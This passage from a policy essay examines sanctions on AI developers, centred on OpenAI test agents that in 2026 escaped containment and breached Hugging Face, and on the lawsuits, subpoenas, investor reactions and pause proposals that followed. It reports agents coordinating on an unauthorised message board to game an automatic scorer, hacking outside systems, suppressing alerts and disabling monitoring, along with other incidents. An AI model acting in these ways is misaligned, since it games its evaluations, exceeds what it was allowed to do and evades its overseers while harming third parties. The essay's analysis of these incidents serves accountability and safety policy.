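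### A small fine as a first rung

Castellón's small fines relied on steady enforcement, with more than one case a day. California has announced no SB 53 penalty against OpenAI since The Midas Project's first complaint in February. The state may be investigating privately, but other developers learn little about the risk of being caught until an investigation produces a result.

A $1 million fine would be useful mainly because of the court ruling that came with it. If a court had ruled promptly on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have known what its safeguard clause meant and could not have called it ambiguous again. The company might also have worried more about the finding than the money, since government customers and insurers could ask about a proven violation. A ruling in OpenAI's favour would also have been useful, because it would have cleared the company and shown where the wording needed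 to be tighter.

This kind of certainty is hard to achieve when every penalty requires a lawsuit. The Attorney General may hesitate to spend months in court over a missing table when the maximum penalty is $1 million. A fixed administrative fine for a missing document, with a right of appeal, would be quicker. The regulator would still need to investigate whether the company had skipped the underlying assessment.

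Congress could also eliminate California's fine before any company pays it. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

A small, certain fine could therefore be a sensible first sanction for a late or incomplete report, which is the milder reading of the September allegations. It would be a poor response to releasing Astra without assessing the risk of losing control of it. The European Commission has stronger penalties for that. OpenAI uses the same framework in both jurisdictions, so a finding in California that the company had breached it would give the Commission good reason to make its own inquiries.

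## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what followed

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after AI agents that the company was testing left their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model set up to work through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face could repair the damage, so this case shows how authorities and companies respond to a serious but recoverable failure.

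### The breach

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it didn't intend to release, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it relied on the test environment to contain the models. OpenAI reported in August that agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents gained administrator-level control of some internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into one other outside service.

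Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

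Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own test run, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they were most often trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators rarely saw signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

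The harm was modest for an attack of this size. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

But the agents had also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code. Attackers who used such access to tamper with popular models could have harmed many of the developers who download them, so the breach was a near miss. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

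### Three earlier alarms

OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving at least three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

The third alarm came on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the supplier about the flaw. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and later used another previously unknown flaw.

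OpenAI's staff had responded more firmly as the trouble grew, much as a system of graduated sanctions would. They left the agents running after the second alarm and shut down the affected service after the third. Each response was proportionate to the damage they had already seen but didn't account for what a group of agents with internet access might do next. The leaders responsible for incidents also hadn't grasped the importance of the message board. Keeping the tests closed until someone had worked out how the agents were cooperating would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

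OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The slow response is partly excusable, since security teams deal with many alerts and most come to nothing. Restarting the tests in July is harder to excuse, because by then the responders had found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents had taken over the service, and OpenAI gave itself only two days to fix the problem.

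METR's independent inquiry, for which it took no payment, can't establish how careless OpenAI was. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the planned repairs. Nearly all the inquiry's data came from 7 to 13 July, so for the alarms in May and June the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account, although that account is fairly damaging to the company.

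### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI itself imposed the first measures that slowed its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it meant to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In its technical report, OpenAI promised stronger isolation for experiments, automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. By then it had also rewritten its safety framework and asked California to toughen a safety law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

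These measures didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A few days later, it held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns, as ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reported.

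A company in a close race probably loses far more from a pause than from a fine under SB 53. In the earlier illustration, where an early release raises OpenAI's revenue by 1%, each week of delay costs the company about $3.8 million. The pauses also came before the next release, which matters most when harm may be unrecoverable.

The pauses were still not sanctions in Ostrom's sense, because no outsider imposed them or could stop OpenAI from ending them. OpenAI may have wanted to reassure regulators and customers, in which case outside pressure was partly responsible. It may also have feared losing control of its own systems, which the agents had also attacked. Either motive would explain why the second pause was much broader than the first.

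### Letters, subpoenas and inquiries

State governments' first step was a letter on 3 August, in which 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) gives their reasons). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they also told the company to keep all material relating to the attack. An order to preserve evidence puts little burden on a company, but it makes a later, harsher step easier.

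Alabama, one of the 15, took that step three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, which legally requires a company to answer. The Next Web found that six of the subpoena's 16 requests repeated the August letter almost word for word.

Alabama also asked for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Those names could help investigators find out whether managers ignored warnings, which is the central question about May and June. But an engineer who expects a state government to collect her name may hesitate to put her next warning in writing. Alabama could have reduced this risk by first requesting the warnings with names removed.

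California acted more slowly but went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, although some reports date the subpoena to October. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI had by then disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

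| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI | 13 |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in some training | 28 |
| 24 August | Alabama | Subpoena | 34 |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley | Senate inquiry | About 50 |
| September | California | Formal investigation | 42 or more |
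| By 25 September | OpenAI | Much broader pause | 66 |
| By 28 September | OpenAI | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | 69 |
| 29 September | A legal nonprofit | Lawsuit against OpenAI | 70 |
| End of September | California | Subpoena | About 71 |
| 12 November | Four advocacy groups | Lawsuit against five developers | 114 |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit against OpenAI | 118 |

The table leaves out the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

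### California's lawsuit

Bonta's 31-page complaint makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or many people. California argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

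Neither claim relies on SB 53, which would have required the state to show that OpenAI broke its own vague promises. The attack also fell far short of the catastrophic harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent. The older laws let Bonta challenge the testing itself, but the outcome is uncertain because a court must decide whether a doctrine that long predates AI covers a test that went wrong.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" when it developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The three earlier alarms are good evidence that the attack was foreseeable, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew it was coming. OpenAI reports that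 the people in charge of incident response had missed the significance of the agents' communication.

The state wants several remedies, and they would affect OpenAI very differently.

The smallest sanction may be the civil penalty, at up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be up to $400,000. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI earns that in under 11 minutes. The total could be far larger for misleading statements, because the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer misled in a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales. Counted that way, a million misled customers would mean up to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

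Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender the profits from its alleged misconduct. In principle, this remedy would make a breach unprofitable even when the first fine is small. But the profit would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI never planned to sell the model that drove most of the attack, and its clearest gains were the time and money it saved by not building a safer test environment.

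A court order would probably matter most. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order would replace OpenAI's voluntary repairs with a duty the company couldn't rewrite. It would also add a harsher penalty for a repeat offence, because California law allows penalties of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Those sums are small for OpenAI, but a judge can also hold a company in contempt.

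No court has ruled on the claims. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). California has an economic reason to be cautious about suing the company. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of it. That investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

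### Disclosure as evidence against the company

OpenAI and Bonta's office disagree about how open the company has been. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical report, the independent inquiry and the company's notices to affected organisations. Bonta's office says OpenAI did not answer detailed questions about the 80 incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

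Both accounts could be true. OpenAI published far more about this failure than xAI or Google did about their missed commitments, but it may still have withheld what investigators needed. The state's case draws on OpenAI's disclosures. International Business Times UK notes that the figure of 80 covers losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October announcement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

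Other developers will notice how the state used those admissions, and their lawyers may advise them to publish less. California could reduce this effect by seeking lower penalties for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly and higher ones where it delayed or withheld evidence. OpenAI deserves only limited credit for candour about the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was trying to identify the attacker.

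### The private lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development practices. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

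LASST relies partly on a California law that took effect in January 2026 and bars defendants that developed or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains how the law applies to OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents. The rule gives developers a reason to contain systems they can't fully predict.

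LASST could still lose its suit against OpenAI. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew about the attack until it was over. LASST also has to show that it suffered harm. It says it had to divert staff and money from other work to explain the breach to regulators and the public. Hugging Face would be a much more natural plaintiff, but it was conciliatory and joined OpenAI's programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

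On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That would be a far harsher remedy than the one California seeks against OpenAI alone, and a court would need strong evidence about each company before granting it.

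### Was OpenAI singled out?

Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to "single out" OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI developers had identified. The wording is careful, since identifying a problem is different from causing a large breach. But other developers' models have certainly entered systems without permission.

Anthropic's case is the closest comparison. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. It halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the lead plaintiff against the five developers, adds two more cases in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An Anthropic model sent a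 false report to the Philadelphia police, and Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main known breaches | Hugging Face and one other service in July | Three organisations, disclosed in July |
| Own response | Training pauses, a model held back | Hacking tests halted, some training paused |
| Letter from 15 states in August | Yes | No |
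| Lawsuit by California | Yes | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Yes | Yes |
| Private suit of 12 November | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI therefore has a point about the states. They sent their letter only to OpenAI, four days after Anthropic's disclosure. There are good reasons to treat OpenAI more severely, including the 700 agents that joined the attack, the alarms beforehand and the victim going public first. But these reasons don't explain why the states sent Anthropic no letter.

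In June, the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours over a jailbreak that had harmed nobody. No comparable order is known to have followed OpenAI's attack on another company. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, although the customer version had safeguards that the test version lacked. A single authority judging both events on the same scale would hardly have chosen these responses.

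Google and Meta seem to have faced fewer consequences than OpenAI or Anthropic. They are defendants in the November suit, but the four incidents that open the complaint all involve those two companies. The plaintiffs still want the same freeze for all five defendants. The problem also extends beyond American companies. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, saw a model from China's Alibaba try to send a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test.

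A state with a limited number of investigators can reasonably start with the largest known breach, but stopping there would be unfair. If California never follows up the smaller breaches, Anthropic and Google will learn mainly to avoid being the worst offender.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

Another OpenAI incident looks more sensitive than the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. The four advocacy groups describe the incident, known as the Medicare portal case, as unauthorised access to a government healthcare database. It became widely known only on 23 September, when the BBC and *The New York Times* reported it.

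The case had little separate effect on OpenAI in the United States. By the time it became public, Alabama had already issued its subpoena and California was investigating. Bonta later cited the Australian access as one incident among many. Entering a health database might have seemed serious enough for its own response if it had come first, but the Hugging Face attack had already shaped the debate.

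These incidents also show why repeat offences are hard to count. The Australian incident came before the Hugging Face breach but became public two months after it. A regulator that started counting in July would treat the Australian incident as a second offence, although OpenAI had no earlier penalty to learn from. Repeat-offence penalties make most sense for breaches that happen after a company has been warned. Earlier breaches can show how widespread the problem was, or that the company was hiding something, but they don't show that it ignored a sanction.

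The same problem affects the 80 incidents. A company that reviews its old records thoroughly will find more past failures than one that doesn't look. If each discovery counts as another breach, the careful company faces heavier penalties sooner.

### How the response escalated

The states' response escalated from a letter to subpoenas and then a lawsuit. In California, Bonta went from an investigation to a subpoena to a lawsuit in at most about two and a half months, which is quick for litigation of this size. By comparison, 15 months passed between Philadelphia Electric's worst peer rating and the shutdown of Peach Bottom.

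Repetition played a smaller part in this than it seems. The clearest case of a failure following a warning came on 20 September, when OpenAI's agent got round another internet restriction after the states' letter and Alabama's subpoena. The company responded with its broad pause. Bonta sued eight weeks later, and his stated reasons include the danger of the tests, the many past incidents and the unanswered questions. A good answer to the subpoena might have delayed the lawsuit even if the September incident had never happened.

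The seriousness of the incident explains more of the response. The attack on Hugging Face prompted almost every step in the table, while three earlier alarms inside OpenAI and the Australian access in June prompted no outside response, largely because outsiders didn't know about them. A system that penalises only failures victims discover will usually act too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could describe those signs only because OpenAI published them on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

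OpenAI's other lawsuits also make it hard to isolate the effect of this one. At least eight states were already suing it over alleged harm from ChatGPT, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a suit by British Columbia over a mass shooting. OpenAI may treat one more lawsuit as routine, or the combined pressure may have made it more willing to pause its training than a single incident would have.

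The delays were tolerable because Hugging Face could rebuild its machines. OpenAI received the first outside demand 21 days after the attack ended, and the state sued 126 days after the attack ended. If the agents had caused unrecoverable harm between 11 and 13 July, every step in the table would have come too late. The last realistic chance to prevent such harm was on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests without needing anyone else's permission.

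## Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Frontier developers need enormous sums for chips and data centres, so their investors could punish a broken safety commitment far more heavily than California can. There is little public sign that investors have done so.

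### What investors and insurers could do

The most direct penalty is a lower valuation. If investors had valued OpenAI 1% lower because of the breach, its owners would have lost $14 billion on paper, 14,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The cost of raising money would have risen by much less. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would have had to sell about 2.16% of its shares instead of 2.14%, a difference worth about $300 million.

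Investors can put conditions on funding, for example by releasing each instalment only after an outside audit. Shareholders can vote against directors, or propose that a company report on a risk or change its oversight. Most of these proposals are advisory, so a board can legally ignore one even if it passes. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover. If a company misleads investors about its safeguards and its shares fall when the truth comes out, shareholders can sue for their losses.

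All of these penalties depend on the company's losses rather than the public's, and shareholders can lose only what they invested. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors therefore have more financial reason to worry about an ordinary scandal than about unrecoverable harm.

### Valuations and safety events in date order

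| Date | Safety or government event | Financing event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | Funding round values Anthropic at $300 billion (press report) |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause | |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | |
| March | | Investors value OpenAI at $852 billion |
| Late May | | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion |
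| 1 June | | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares |
| 12 June | Export-control order against Anthropic | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations | |
| September | | Anthropic could list at about $2 trillion (press report) |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces its broad pause | |
| 29 September | | OpenAI seeks money at about $1.4 trillion (press report) |
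| 18 November | | Anthropic sells shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | | Its value rises to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general releases of advanced models | |

The figures marked as press reports describe unfinished deals. Such reports usually rely on unnamed sources, and the final price can be quite different. The December figure comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and the May figures come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

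Anthropic's valuation more than tripled over the six months in which it dropped its pledge and lost the Pentagon's business. Revenue growth probably explains much of the rise. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the quarter after the export-control order. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. That estimate and the $16.3 billion that Anthropic reported for the first half imply that revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. But Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on stronger competing models and users' dislike of several versions of Claude.

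The sequence cannot show what the valuations would have been without these events. OpenAI might have asked for $1.6 trillion if its agents had stayed in their test environment, or investors might have taken the attack as a sign of how capable its models were. Prices also move a lot for other reasons. Early estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion as AI stocks slid, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The shares then opened 34% above the offer price, which added roughly half a trillion dollars in a morning without any obvious safety news. A 1% or 2% penalty would be impossible to detect among movements of that size.

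### Legal risks in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, on 26 October. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages of its own filing to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

One of these risks is that customers will sue over agents that go rogue. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on Reuters, explains that Anthropic's agents have deep access to customers' systems and can work alone for days. An agent could delete data or move money in ways the customer might be unable to reverse. Anthropic caps its liability in its contracts but warns that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate". The law is also unsettled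 on whether an agent's actions will be treated as a product, a service or something else, and on when they bind the customer who deployed it.

Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry. If so, investors in a careful company will lose money because of a careless one's mistakes. This gives large funds that own shares in several developers a reason to press all of them for better safeguards, but it reduces what any one company gains by improving its own.

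The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until it had to describe the danger in a filing that its officers and directors sign. This is partly right, because US law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue the company over a materially false prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. But the warnings also protect Anthropic, because a shareholder who was warned that models might "resist shutdown" can't easily claim later that the company hid this danger. Shareholder lawsuits are therefore better at deterring a company from concealing a breach than from committing one openly.

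The September draft also didn't say how much Anthropic spends on safety work, which it called "resource-intensive", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Investors would need that figure to reward caution. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

### Insurers

The prospectus warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all.

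Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks generally. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain.

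A blanket insurance exclusion is a poor sanction because it applies equally to developers that keep their commitments and those that break them. The insurer of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant required access to inspectors' ratings of the plant, so it could have charged more for bad conduct. An AI insurer would need similar inspections to do the same. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, mentions that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers has risen, but nothing ties that increase to a broken commitment.

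Anthropic can also manage without much insurance. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more. These reserves would cover large fines and compensation, but not a disaster that costs trillions. Refusing insurance would only leave the victims of such a disaster with fewer sources of compensation.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and competitor

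Amazon had better information about Anthropic's safeguards than an ordinary shareholder would. Its researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export-control order and told Anthropic first. On the day of the order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials, according to unnamed people cited by The Irish Times. He reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general rather than Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which suggests that officials may have approached it.

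Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose if the order damaged the company. Anthropic had also agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services over ten years. But Amazon builds AI models too, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers might favour their own products in pricing or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Competition between the two companies may increase, since Amazon announced in July that it was winding down most of its existing models to concentrate on frontier ones.

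The episode shows that a large investor can find weaknesses that most shareholders could not. It does not show that Amazon wanted to punish Anthropic, since reporting a flaw to its developer is normal security practice and the government chose the response.

Amazon doesn't seem to have used its money as a sanction either. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a site for investors, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones, but there is no indication that the milestones concern safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that the day before Anthropic priced its shares, Jassy told CNBC that Amazon planned to hold its stake for a long time.

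It is harder to tell whether other investors have set safety conditions or sold stakes over a broken promise, because private funding contracts are usually confidential and a fund can sell without giving its reasons. The estate of the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold a stake of about 8% in Anthropic in 2024, but it did so as part of its liquidation.

### Shareholder votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

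Shareholder resolutions leave a public record. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reports that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6% of votes in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

| AI proposal in 2026 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Report on how data centres and AI affect climate targets | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% |
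| Report on the risks of using data improperly in AI | Alphabet 12.3%, Meta 10.2% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet 3.7% |
| Create a workers' advisory council on AI | Amazon 0.001% |

None of the proposals that Glass Lewis describes concerned a broken safety commitment, such as Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported, the day before Alphabet's annual meeting, that investors managing $1.15 trillion had pressed the company in June to explain how it monitors governments' use of its AI. All ten shareholder proposals at that meeting failed.

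Part of the explanation is that founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta through special shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that without the ten-vote shares, support for a proposal to give every share one vote would have been 96% instead of 31%. The same adjustment would raise support for the audit committee proposal only from 3.7% to about 11%, even if all its supporters held ordinary shares. So most other shareholders also opposed it, and Glass Lewis suggests that they may have thought audit committees were already overloaded. Glass Lewis also finds that investors want a clear problem and a sensible remedy before they override a board, so a proposal tied to a specific missed promise might do better.

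Such a proposal might never reach a vote. In 2026, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to exclude shareholder proposals. *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that Amazon moved to exclude at least seven proposals, on subjects including AI, and that none of the seven went to a vote. In 2025, when the staff still reviewed exclusions, they agreed with Amazon on only five of twelve. Investors had also filed only 275 environmental and social proposals at US companies by the end of June 2026, down from 482 a year earlier, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

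Votes on executive pay may be a better way to apply pressure. These votes are also advisory, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* reports that companies with poor results consulted their shareholders, and that nearly all won more than 80% support the next year. Shareholders could demand that bonuses depend on keeping safety commitments, and vote against the pay plan if the board refuses.

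### Will a public listing make developers more careful?

Anthropic's stock market listing should make investor pressure easier to see. Its shares now have a price every trading day, so researchers can compare their price changes with the rest of the market's after an incident. The company must also publish regular accounts and disclose important risks.

Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. The directors must balance the two because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders in such a corporation normally need 2% of its shares to sue over that duty, but once the shares are listed, a holding worth $2 million is enough. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2% would cost $40 billion. The directors would still have a strong defence, because courts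 defer to informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision.

The opposing argument is that shareholders will reward growth, which favours speed. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from usage but must pay for the computing power it has bought whether or not it uses it. Mowshowitz estimates these commitments at roughly $800 billion. A pause would reduce the company's income while the bills continued. If Anthropic paused for safety without warning and its shares fell, it could also face a lawsuit. Investors seem to have found the dangers tolerable, as they ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered.

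Shareholders don't always want developers to move faster. SOC Investment Group (2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell 7% in October after the company spent more on infrastructure than analysts expected. The group has filed a proposal asking Amazon to disclose its returns on AI. Such pressure could slow the race, but the proposal is about profit, and a company could satisfy it as easily by cutting safety research as by buying fewer chips.

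Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't force them to hurry or to keep a safety promise. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later the company paused general releases. The pause is early evidence against the claim that a listing forces a developer to rush, but Anthropic had already collected the money from the listing and may not need more from investors for some time. OpenAI was still looking for funds in September, so its investors had more power to demand conditions.

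## Proposals for penalties that act before the harm

An investor that pays only after an outside audit could stop a risky project before it starts. Most penalties that AI developers have faced came after a missed deadline, a release or an attack. Four proposals would impose or threaten penalties earlier.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who enforces it | What someone has to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model shows a dangerous ability in a test | Other developers or governments | The test result, and any developer that keeps working |
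| Near-miss damages | A small harm reveals the risk of a far larger one | Injured people and the courts | The small harm, and which system caused it |
| Prior approval | A developer wants to continue training or release a model | A regulator | Unapproved training, and false evidence in an application |
| Ladder of procedural breaches | A developer misses a promised safety step | A regulator, with a judge for long suspensions | Each missed step, including those inside the company |

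### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme for frontier developers based on tests of dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) places it among several proposals in which test results determine whether a developer may keep developing or deploying a model. The tests cover abilities such as hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and doing AI research.

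A joint pause would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone while careless rivals continue. A developer whose rivals also stop loses time but few customers.

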